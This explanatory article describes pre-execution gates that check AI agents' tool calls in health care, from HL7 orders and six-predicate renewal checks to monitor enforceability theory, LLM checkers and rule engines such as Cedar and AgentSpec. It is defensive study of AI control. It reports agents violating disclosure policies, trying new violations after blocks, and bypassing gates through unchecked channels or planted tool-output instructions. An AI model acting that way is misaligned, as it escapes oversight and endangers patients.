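# Checking AI agents' actions against legal and clinical rules before they are carried out

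## What a check before execution is and how it decides

A pre-execution check is software that examines an action an AI agent has requested and decides, before the action takes effect, whether to allow it. In health care, the action may be a prescription renewal, a change to a patient's record or a disclosure of data, and the check compares it with the law, clinical standards and the institution's own policy. The idea has earlier forms in computer security and hospital ordering software. In computer security, a "reference monitor" sits between programs and the resources they request. *Tether* (2026), a paper on supervising command-line agents, credits this design to Anderson (1972). Hospital ordering software checks drug orders for problems such as interactions before accepting them.

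### The agent, the proposed action and the gate

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read a database, send a message or write to a record. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop, where at each step the model either replies in text or calls a tool, and the tool's output joins the context for the next step. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "agentic" for systems that pursue an explicit goal through such a loop. It also distinguishes the level of agency involved in drafting orders for a clinician to approve from that involved in placing an order autonomously.

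The model itself changes nothing in the record. It emits a request, and a host program carries the request out. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, a request consists mainly of the tool's name and a set of arguments. A request to renew a prescription might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "renew_prescription",
  "arguments": {
    "patient": "P-1042",
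    "drug": "lisinopril 10 mg",
    "days_supply": 90,
    "repeats": 0,
    "responsible_clinician": "C-207"
  }
}
```

An agent's action is only proposed until the host runs it. The host attaches facts that the model should not supply itself, such as the time and the identity of the person the agent works for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds to that list whether the instruction came from that person or from a document the agent retrieved.

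Real medication orders have more fields, and many of them may be empty. In HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, part of a widely used standard for exchanging health data, the only mandatory top-level fields are the order's status, its intent, the drug and the patient. The requester, the date of writing and the days' supply are optional, so a correctly formatted order can still lack information needed to apply a legal or clinical rule. The intent field distinguishes proposals from orders. The expectation in a draft of HL7's *MedicationRequest definitions* is that a device may create a proposal but only a practitioner may create an original order.

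The gate is the component between the proposed action and its execution. In practice it is often a gateway or proxy in front of the tool server. Ordinary access control settles whether a user may reach a resource, whereas a gate on the tool call can stop an agent with lawful access to a chart from placing an order in it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write the simplest version as a function:

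*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

If the function returns "reject", the host never calls the tool, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. Some rules also need the trace, the ordered log of the agent's actions so far in the task. For example, one of Reddy and colleagues' gates blocks any write to a record that the agent has not yet read in the session.

Such a gate is useful when the tool allows actions that the rules forbid. Reddy and colleagues worked with a simulated airline whose cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request, including cancellations that the airline's written policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures they observed left the database in a wrong state with no error message. The gate adds little if the tool already checks the same preconditions itself.

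### What the gate adds to other safeguards

Training changes how often a model attempts a forbidden action. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on a set of customer-service tasks, the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement fell from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old and newer ones may well do better, but a lower rate does not rule out any particular action.

Instructions in the prompt have the same limit. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models a tool that returned direct identifiers and asked them clinical questions that could be answered without knowing who the patient was. Under the strictest written policy, three of the models still called the tool in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A count of zero is evidence only about the requests tested, so it doesn't establish that the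 prompt is sufficient for an institution running one of those two models. A precondition can instead be enforced in code. In an experiment in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), an agent had to verify the user before writing anything. With that rule enforced at the tool call, none of 467 write calls ran before verification. Without the rule, 4.3% of the same agent's writes were unauthorised.

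Approval before deployment concerns the system as a whole. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), who propose the *ClinGuard* framework for governing clinical agents, note that a model registry documents a system before it goes live and that later monitoring typically detects drift across a population after the actions have happened. Neither produces a decision about this patient's renewal. An audit can examine individual actions, but only after they happen, and an auditor who reads only the agent's answers may find nothing. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, between 48% and 93% of the identifier calls under the strictest policy left no identifier in the final answer. An access log would show those calls, but only after the agent had received the data.

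A person can also do the check. The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Wu and colleagues object that human review depends on attention and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. A clinician who must approve every trivial request will probably read few of them closely, which is a reason to send people only the cases that need human review.

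### A worked example: renewing a blood-pressure drug for 90 days

Suppose a clinic lets an agent handle routine renewals, and the agent submits the request shown above. Lisinopril is a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium in the blood. The clinic's gate tests six predicates (yes-or-no conditions). The rules here are invented for illustration and do not state any country's law or medical guideline.

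| Source of the rule | Predicate | Where the gate finds the fact | Verdict if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The responsible clinician holds a current licence to prescribe | Licensing register | Block |
| Law | The drug is not a controlled substance | Official drug schedule | Block |
| Clinical standard | Potassium, as measured in the last 12 months, is at most 5.0 mmol/L | Laboratory system | Escalate |
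| Clinical standard | No drug the patient now takes interacts with this one | Medication list and interaction database | Escalate |
| Clinic policy | The drug is on the list that the agent may renew | Clinic's policy file | Block |
| Clinic policy | The request names a clinician responsible for this patient | Request and staff directory | Return for revision |

If all six predicates are true, the verdict is *allow* and the host writes the renewal. If the agent had asked for a controlled painkiller, the verdict would be *block*, because no correction could make the request admissible. If the clinician field is empty, the verdict is *return for revision*. The agent receives the reason, fills in the field and submits a new proposed action, which the gate tests from the beginning. If the potassium result is 5.6, the verdict is *escalate*. A doctor may have good reason to renew anyway, perhaps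 at a lower dose, so the proposal and the reason for the verdict go to the responsible clinician.

Wu and colleagues' framework uses the same four verdicts under slightly different names, but not every system uses all four. *Sapien* (2026) returns denials to the agent and not to the user, to avoid shifting the work of enforcement onto the user. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the feedback directs the agent to correct the call, obtain missing information or explain why it cannot fulfil the request. After a second objection, the feedback directs the agent to stop calling the tool and answer the user.

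If the gate finds no potassium value, the predicate is neither true nor false, and a program that handles only those two values will produce one of them by accident. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rule engines, therefore requires a logical "unknown" to be kept apart from a failed call. In the renewal, if the laboratory system answers but holds no result from the last 12 months, the verdict is *return for revision*, since the agent can propose a blood test first. If the laboratory system does not answer, a blood test is the wrong remedy because the patient may have had one last week, so the gate tries again and then escalates.

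It does not allow the renewal in either case. Wu and colleagues make it a fixed requirement that unresolved uncertainty never leads to an approval. Reddy and colleagues chose the opposite for errors in the gate's own code. If a gate crashes, the original call goes through, so that programming faults do not stop legitimate work. That is reasonable for a simulated airline, but in the clinic a crash during the laboratory query would let the agent issue the drug without any check of potassium.

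Since all six predicates must hold, the combined result follows a three-valued "and". It is false if any predicate is false, unknown if none is false but at least one is unknown, and true only if all are true. The check therefore blocks a controlled drug even if the potassium value is missing, and nobody needs to get that value from the laboratory first. If failed or unknown predicates lead to different verdicts, the clinic needs an order of precedence, such as block, then escalate, then return for revision. Handschuh and colleagues recommend declaring such an order, with the strictest verdict winning and silence from a source treated as a reason for caution. The gates in Reddy and colleagues' experiment run in sequence and stop at the first rejection. This is simpler, but an agent that has made three mistakes may need three attempts before the gates have reported them all.

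### The rule, the facts and the path to the tool

A gate can apply its logic perfectly and still let a harmful renewal through. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the clearest account of how this happens. It introduces a rule language for agents, proves properties of the language's core with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and lists what those proofs assume.

The rule has to express what its makers intended. In the running example, an agent may send the public part of a report to a colleague, once. If the policy omits a condition on where the text came from, the agent can send her unrelated public text, and the monitor will pass it, correctly under the policy as written. Likewise, if the clinic meant to exclude pregnant patients but nobody wrote that down, all six predicates are true for a pregnant patient. A rule can also test the wrong thing. Suppose the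 clinic caps renewals at 90 days and a programmer tests the days'-supply field. In HL7's format the number of repeats does not include the first dispensing, so an order for 90 days with three repeats passes the check but authorises 360 days of tablets.

The facts used in the check must also be correct. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a compromised directory that returns a wrong address even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. A clinical equivalent is a potassium result filed under the wrong patient. The gate should read that result directly from the laboratory system, because if it accepts a value the agent typed into the request, it is checking only the agent's claim. Human approval is another such fact. The monitor in *Agenra* can confirm that an approval exists and has not been used before, but not that the reviewer judged well.

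The facts can also change in the seconds between the check and the write, for example if another doctor prescribes an interacting drug. Wu and colleagues test each proposal against a frozen, time-stamped copy of the patient's data and a fixed version of the rules. An investigator can then reproduce the verdict later, but the copy does not show what has changed since it was made. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) discusses the usual remedy, which is to make the check and the action a single indivisible step.

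Finally, every route to the effect has to pass through the gate. If the agent can also send free-text messages to pharmacies, for example, it can request the renewal in a message, which the gate on the renewal tool will not check. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the tool layer can check only the actions an agent declares, and places its own monitor lower down, where all the host's input and output passes. Wu and colleagues use permissions, so that the only connections that can change anything carry the minimum rights each action needs. The agent must also be unable to alter the gate. In *Agenra*, it may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals.

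### Deterministic rules and LLM checkers

The six predicates of the renewal example are deterministic rules, tests in code or logic that always give the same verdict on the same inputs. They take little computing power and anyone can inspect them, but every condition must be in a form that a program can evaluate. Many written rules are hard to put in that form because they contain an open term, a word whose application needs judgment. If the clinic's policy said that the patient must be "stable on the current dose", no database field would show whether the patient met that condition. A programmer can replace an open term with something measurable, but the new test may get some cases wrong. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A programmer could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply exactly matches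 the word "compensation". The program could enforce that test, but it would turn away customers who ask in other words.

The alternative is an LLM checker, a language model that runs separately from the agent's reasoning, reads the proposed action and judges whether it complies. It can interpret "stable" from the notes, but it can also be wrong and may be open to the same persuasion as the agent.

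Both kinds of checker make two types of error. A miss allows an action that violates the rules, and a false block stops one that complies. Lee and colleagues measured both types on a fixed set of calls proposed by one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The set had 1,356 calls for identifiers that the task did not need and 3,832 for identifiers that it did need.

| Checker | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
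| The same model as the agent | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| A different model (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0% | 0.574% |
| Deterministic rule based on task type | 0% | 0% |

The rule's perfect score is an upper bound, because the rule used the study's own labels for which tasks needed identifiers. The two models also had help, since their instructions included the criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks. The first checker's misses all came from one of the framings in which the user tried to override the policy. Its errors were therefore concentrated where an attacker would look for them, which an average miss rate does not show.

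Small error rates can also mislead about how a gate will feel in use. Block precision is the share of blocked actions that would in fact have been violations. If *v* is the share of proposed actions that violate a rule, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

block precision = *v*(1 − *m*) / [*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*]

About 26% of the calls in that test set were violations, and the first checker's block precision, the share of its blocks that stopped actual violations, works out to roughly 97%. If only 1% of calls were violations, which may be closer to routine clinic work, the same error rates would lower precision to about 44%, so more than half of the blocks would stop legitimate actions.

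A deterministic rule gives the same answer every time it sees the same input, but that answer can be wrong. In the airline experiment, Reddy and colleagues found that one coded gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, while only 5% of another gate's blocks were correct.

Designers often combine code and model checks. The gate in *Think Before You Act* first runs compiled code to catch violations that can be established from the records alone, then asks a model about the policy and the conversation. For the renewal, code would check the licence, the drug schedule and the potassium value, and a language model would judge only "stable on the current dose". Lee and colleagues similarly advise using model-based gates sparingly, because such a gate requires an extra model call and adds a second processor of the patient's data.

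## What theory says such a check can enforce

A gate can enforce only certain kinds of rule, even if its code has no bugs and its facts are correct. Computer scientists worked out most of these limits before language models existed, by studying programs that monitor other programs as they run.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers mechanisms, such as firewalls and reference monitors, that observe a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. It shows that these mechanisms can enforce only "safety properties", because they can base their decisions only on the steps so far, not on what the program would do later or might have done in other runs.

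The term is technical and has nothing to do with whether a rule protects anyone. An execution is a sequence of steps, finite or infinite, and a property is a test that each execution passes or fails on its own. It is a safety property if every failing execution has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. If *P* is the set of acceptable executions and σ is any execution, then

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ for some *i*, every continuation τ gives σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

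where σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of σ.

Schneider's simplest example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first to the second, where it terminates any program that tries to send a message. A clinic could use the same design to block disclosures after a patient withdraws consent.

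Information-flow policies fall outside the class of policies a monitor can enforce. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which can't be determined from a single execution. A monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead, such as a ban on all messages after a read, but this also blocks harmless messages.

Such a check also cannot guarantee that something will eventually happen. Schneider describes a monitor that prevents a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service. The seller can still do nothing, and because delivery could always come later, there is never a point at which the seller has definitely failed to deliver.

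Several monitors in series enforce all of their safety properties, so a clinic could put the six predicates of the renewal example in separate components.

### Monitors that can hold back and insert actions

Later work let the monitor do more than terminate the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) models monitors that can drop a single action, insert a new one, or do both. A monitor that can do both is called an edit automaton. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, so that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, so that executions that already obey the policy keep their meaning. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any policy by letting nothing through.

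An edit automaton can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, as Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. It does this by holding actions back while the program continues as if they had succeeded, then releasing them once the whole sequence is acceptable. The standard example is a database transaction, which the monitor releases only when it is finished because a partial transaction is unacceptable.

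An edit automaton cannot enforce the rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed if a program uses two or more resources. At least one may be open at every moment, so the automaton would never reach a point where it could release the actions it has held back. A rule that every referral must eventually be answered poses a similar problem in a clinic where some referral is always waiting.

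Practical limits matter more for agents. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide that the email should not have gone out. Many programs also need the result of one action before they can choose the next, so any delay changes the outcome. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it must let each compliant action through before the program takes its next step, and nothing else restricts what the program may attempt. This holds even if the monitor can drop or insert actions. Those powers can let it enforce more if something else, such as a prior analysis of the program, has already ruled out some sequences of actions. An agent that reads each tool's output before its next step usually needs a monitor that works in this step-by-step way.

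### Gates over irreversible tool calls

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, carried these results over to agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. The running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies:

- It must not email personal information to anyone outside an approved list.
- It must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in one day.
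- It must send nothing after the user revokes access.

Ray's gate bases its verdict on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed set of predicates. It may allow the action, block it or substitute another. Ray defines the two requirements as follows:

- A gate is **sound** if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never form a sequence that already breaks the policy beyond repair.
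- A gate is **transparent** if, whenever the full stream of proposals complies, every action in it passes unchanged and at once.

Ray's main theorem assumes that the predicates are always right. For any policy that permits at least one sequence of actions, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise which sequences are still acceptable. In Ray's model, this memory consists of a finite set of states, a limited number of stored values and a counter for each key, such as the running total for each recipient.

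One direction of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the current state and refuses exactly those proposals that would lead to a forbidden state. The gate is sound because an agent can break a safety property only by entering a forbidden state, and transparent because a compliant stream of proposals never leads to one.

The converse can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a sound and transparent gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite sequence of actions whose every finite beginning can be extended to an acceptable sequence. If an agent proposes that forbidden sequence one action at a time, transparency requires the gate to allow each action, because the proposals so far match the start of some acceptable sequence. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound.

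Ray's counterexample is the policy that a confirmation must follow every payment. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a gate has to decide when the agent proposes the payment. Blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have confirmed it. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, nobody can take the money back. Substituting a different action or deciding at random does not help. Escalating to a person fits the theorem only if that person always returns an acceptable action, and Ray makes no claim about fallible reviewers.

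The order in which a rule requires events to happen affects whether a gate can enforce it. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with one bit of memory per payment, which records whether that payment has been confirmed.

A rule that can never block anything is probably a drafting mistake, and an institution would like software to find such rules. Ray also proved that if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can tell for every rule whether it can ever block anything. The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up and each is compared only with fixed numbers. That restricted language still covers spending caps, quotas, authentication before access and the ban on sending after revocation. Ray supports the result with a written proof and a program that exhaustively compares small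 cases, which is weaker evidence than the machine-checked proofs behind *Agenra*.

### Prohibitions and duties

A gate works well for the many prohibitions in law and medicine, but both fields also impose duties, such as following up an abnormal test result. The rule "Every abnormal potassium result must have a later follow-up" has the same form as the payment rule. No finite trace violates it, because the follow-up could still come later. If an agent reads the result and then does nothing, it never proposes an action for the gate to block, so the patient can go without care even when all the gate's verdicts are correct.

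Part of a duty can often be rewritten as a prohibition. The clinic could forbid the agent to close a case, or to renew the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, while an abnormal result has no follow-up. An agent that has to close the case to finish its task must then arrange the follow-up first. The prohibition does nothing about an agent that leaves the case open. It can also harm a patient, who might lose the drug because somebody else forgot to book a blood test.

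To carry out a duty, the system needs a component that can start actions. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), a paper on European data-protection law, models an enforcer that can cause some actions and suppress others. Suppressing actions is enough to stop an unlawful use of data, but to erase personal data, the enforcer needs an interface that lets it perform the erasure itself.

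Erasure is an easy case because software can do all of it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot insert an action that depends on a secret key it does not hold. Similarly, it cannot supply a doctor's signature or clinical judgment. For a potassium result, software can create a task or send a reminder, and hospitals can separately monitor for overdue duties, but a person still has to decide what the result means.

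### What a deadline changes

Suppose the clinic's rule requires a follow-up within 14 days. If day 14 passes without one, the rule has been broken and no later action can repair the violation. The deadline therefore makes the duty a safety property, but a gate still cannot enforce it.

Schneider noticed that halting a program cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The clock keeps running after the program halts, so the violation occurs anyway. Halting does prevent a violation if the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds. Schneider's theorem therefore gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for enforcement.

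Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, supplied the missing condition. They divided actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if it can always prevent the violation by refusing a controllable action. They illustrated this with two rules that have the same time limit:

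| Rule | Action that breaks it | Enforceable by blocking? |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure, no login for three time units | A login, which the monitor can refuse | Yes |
| After a request, delivery within three time units | A clock tick, which nothing can refuse | No |

A request followed by three ticks still complies with the delivery rule, so the monitor has to accept it. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. By the same reasoning, a clinic's gate can enforce a minimum interval between two renewals but not a maximum interval between an abnormal result and its follow-up.

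A deadline is more useful to a component that can act on its own. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) inserts a missing event just before time runs out, and without a deadline there would be no last moment for doing so. Software could erase a record on the last permitted day, but for a clinical follow-up due by day 14 it would need to alert someone well before then, so that the person has time to act.

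### Checkers that make mistakes

Ray's theorem about sound and transparent gates depends on predicates that are always right. An LLM checker can be wrong, so Ray analyses fallible checkers separately.

Ray's checkers return a score, and the gate blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. For each miss rate that an institution will tolerate, the information available before the action determines the lowest possible false-block rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, identifies the rule that achieves this rate. The rule divides the probability of the evidence if the action violates the policy by its probability if the action complies, and blocks the action when the ratio is high enough. A second model or a better prompt may bring a poor checker closer to this minimum, but neither can go below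 it using the same information.

Additional information can lower the limit if the checker can use it. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with one call in each pair prompted by the trusted user and the other by untrusted tool output. A checker that saw only the calls could not tell them apart, so it would rank the unauthorised one higher in 50% of pairs, counting ties as half. When models were also given the context, one with 7 billion parameters scored 97%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with half a billion scored 50%.

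The effect of rare violations on block precision is easiest to see in counts. Suppose 1% of 10,000 proposed actions violate a rule, and the checker misses 5% of violations and blocks 5% of compliant actions.

| | Violating | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Allowed | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 blocked actions, 95 are violations, so block precision is 16%. The gate blocks 95% of violations, but a person reviewing the blocked actions will find about five legitimate ones for every violation. Raising precision to 50% at the same miss rate would require a false-block rate below 1%. Precision measured in experiments varies widely, even between coded gates in the same simulated airline.

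Misses also accumulate over a long task. If each proposal violates the rule with probability *q*, the miss rate is β and the steps are independent, the chance that at least one violation gets through in *H* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*

With the numbers above and 20 steps, this is about 1%. For an agent that proposes a violation at every step it is 64%.

### What a conformal certificate promises

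Conformal calibration gives an institution a guarantee about missed violations that does not depend on knowing how the checker's scores are distributed. The institution collects *n* known violations, has the checker score them and picks a tolerated miss rate δ. It then sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of those scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down. With 99 violations and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, *k* is 5, so the gate blocks any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest known violation.

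The certificate limits the probability that a violation gets through to at most δ, averaged over future cases and random choices of calibration examples. This limit may not hold for a particular calibration set or kind of patient. It also requires future violations to resemble the collected ones, as if all had come from the same source in random order. Anyone who can change the text the checker reads can break that condition and push the miss rate above δ.

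The certificate does not limit false blocks. If the institution has fewer than 19 known violations and wants a 5% miss rate, *k* is zero and the procedure blocks every action. This satisfies the certificate because no violation gets through.

Longer tasks require more calibration data. To keep the risk across a 20-step task at 5%, the basic method must keep the miss rate at each step to 0.25%, and calibrating it to that rate requires at least 399 known violations. If 1% of proposals are violations, staff would have to label about 40,000 proposals to find that many. Ray shows that calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division by 20, but the tasks used for calibration must then resemble future tasks as a whole.

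Ray tested 23 checkers on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Of these instructions, 35 were violations. Calibration used half the data at a time, which left too few violations for a 5% target, so all 23 checkers blocked everything at that target. At a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and falsely blocked 78% of compliant instructions. These checkers read short instructions without the surrounding conversation, so the figures do not predict how a clinical checker would perform.

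A better checker can meet the same target while blocking far fewer compliant actions. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, also with a 10% target, a checker that performed close to chance blocked every compliant action. A checker with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of them, and one with 7 billion blocked only 3%. The set is small, and it was easy for the larger models.

### When a block changes what the agent proposes next

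All these calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, regardless of any refusals. But an agent will often try something else after a refusal, and records gathered without a gate contain no such attempts.

Ray gives a small model in which this matters a lot. The agent's proposal scores high in 40% of tasks and low in the other 60%. High-scoring proposals are violations 80% of the time and low-scoring ones 20% of the time, so without a gate, 44% of tasks end in a violation. Based on those records, a gate that blocked high-scoring proposals would leave only the low-scoring violations, which occur in 12% of tasks.

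In the model, however, a blocked agent tries once more. When the gate blocks a high-scoring proposal, the agent's second attempt is a violation 60% of the time, but it gets a low score, so the gate allows it. These second attempts add 24 percentage points to the violation rate, bringing it to 36% of tasks, three times the predicted figure. A clinic that ran its gate for a month without blocking anything, only recording what it would have blocked, would have no data on second attempts either.

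Ray proved that an institution cannot determine how much blocking it needs to prevent every violation from checker scores and records of its system running without blocking. The proof compares two systems that behave identically until an action is blocked, so those records and scores cannot distinguish them. After a block, one system stops and the other may propose a new violation, which means the second needs more blocking.

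A gate can wrongly block fewer proposals by taking its earlier refusals into account. In the same small model, a second attempt always gets the same low score, but it is a violation only 2% of the time if it follows a blocked low-scoring proposal. When violations are kept to 5% of tasks, a gate that uses the full history wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 proposals per task, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold.

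Ray also ran a real agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, through 949 AgentDojo tasks with and without a gate. These tasks include text planted in tool outputs to divert the agent from the user's request.

| Condition | Successful attacks | Share of calls blocked | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 (4.7%) | – | 25.4% |
| Checker with 3 billion parameters | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
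| Checker with 7 billion parameters | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller checker prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one interfered much less, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

A separate run compared the results of 389 individual tasks with and without the gate. With the smaller checker, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger checker, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. Variation between runs could explain some of them, since a language model may act differently on the same task twice. Both the agent and the checkers were small models, so the size of the effect may not be the same in current systems.

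## Rule languages and checkers for agents' tool calls

The clinic's renewal gate needs a language for its rules and a program that applies them. Existing designs differ mainly in how much of the agent's behaviour a rule can cover. Some check each proposed action alone, others search the trace, and one verifies a whole plan before the agent acts.

### Cedar and OPA: one request at a time

Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA) are open-source engines for policy-as-code, which means that the rules sit in their own files and a separate program evaluates them. Both predate the current interest in AI agents and serve ordinary software as well. The host program sends the engine a description of a request, the engine returns a decision, and the host enforces the decision.

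A Cedar request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any further facts. For the renewal, the principal would be the agent and the resource would be the patient's record. A rule against renewing controlled drugs could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"renew_prescription",
  resource
)
when { context.controlled_drug };
```

Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a single matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. It always returns either allow or deny. OPA, whose rule language is Rego, accepts any structured data as input and can return structured data, so a clinic could have it return all four verdicts.

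In both languages, a missing fact can disable a rule that denies requests. If the host leaves `controlled_drug` out of the context, the rule above produces an error and Cedar skips it, so the renewal goes through if a `permit` rule matches. An OPA rule that denies a request when a field is true also has no effect if the field is absent. Putting the condition in the `permit` rule is safer, so that Cedar permits a renewal only when `context.controlled_drug == false`. If the field is missing, no `permit` rule matches and Cedar denies the request.

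Neither engine stores the agent's previous calls. A rule that the agent must read a record before writing to it works only if the host tracks whether the agent has read the record and passes that to the engine, for example as a field called `record_read`.

### Policies on the path already taken

Many rules need that kind of history. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the organisation. Each step may be harmless on its own, but together they may leak data. Their framework treats every policy as a function of the path, their word for the trace:

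π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The function has four inputs:

- *A* is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- *P* is the path so far, including the input and output of each completed step.
- *s* is the proposed action and its input. Its output is still unknown.
- Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have seen which kinds of data.

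Ordinary access control is a special case of the function that usually checks only the agent's identity and the type of action. A Cedar rule can also check the context. Prompting does not fit the function because it does not evaluate actions.

The shared record matters when agents break a rule only in combination. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. If an advisory agent sees confidential deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent, the two may together breach that separation even though each stayed within its own permissions.

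One of their example policies requires human approval before external actions:

π = 1 if *A* is high-risk, *s* is an external action and *P* contains no human approval; otherwise π = 0

As the policy is written, one approval anywhere in the path satisfies it for every later external action. A clinic would want the approval to specify the disclosure it covers.

Most policies need only a few facts from the path, such as whether approval has occurred or how sensitive the data was. The engine can update those facts after each step and discard the rest, which avoids a slow search of a long path at every step. The function must also be deterministic, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. An organisation can still use an LLM checker, but the checker's judgment is recorded as another step in the path, and a deterministic policy then reads that judgment.

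To combine several policies, the framework computes

*v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π*ⱼ*)

and interprets *v* as the probability of at least one violation. That is correct only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, even if all ten respond to the same suspicious feature. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of risk scores among the open problems. Most practical policies, they expect, will simply return 0 or 1, which avoids much of the difficulty and suits legal prohibitions better.

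The framework comes with no experiments. It also assumes, without proof, that every action passes through the policy engine. An agent that can write and run code might bypass the engine by calling a tool directly. If an outside company runs the agent and supplies only logs, the engine can detect violations afterwards but cannot prevent them.

### AgentSpec: trigger, predicate and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small rule language specifically for agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more predicates to check, and an enforcement action. The clinic's potassium rule could read:

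```
rule @inspect_potassium
trigger
  renew_prescription
check
  !potassium_at_most_5
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a renewal, AgentSpec runs the predicate, a Python function. The exclamation mark means "not", so if potassium is above the limit, the agent pauses and a person decides whether to proceed. Other enforcement actions stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the agent about the violation and let it plan a correction. A rule can trigger before an action, after a change in the environment, or when the agent finishes its task.

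A rule fires only if all its predicates are true. An action that fires no rule goes ahead, whereas Cedar would deny it by default. Predicates return only true or false, so they have no separate value for missing data, such as an absent potassium result. They can inspect the agent's earlier steps, but the language has no terms for "before" or "after", so the programmer has to check the order of steps in Python.

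Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs. In two of the benchmark's 25 categories, the agent's code did not contain the requested fault, so there was nothing to flag. The rules flagged 91% of the programs in the other 23 categories, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' claim of over 90%. Most of the programs they missed in those 23 categories involved side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25.

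The researchers also reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and judged 58 of them harmless, so about 83% of the flags were correct.

When given rules, a household robot agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop, but its success on safe instructions fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system with rules obeyed the law in all eight scenarios tested. Evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, excluding the wait for a person or a language model when a rule calls for one. The code and robot agents needed 10 to 25 seconds for a task.

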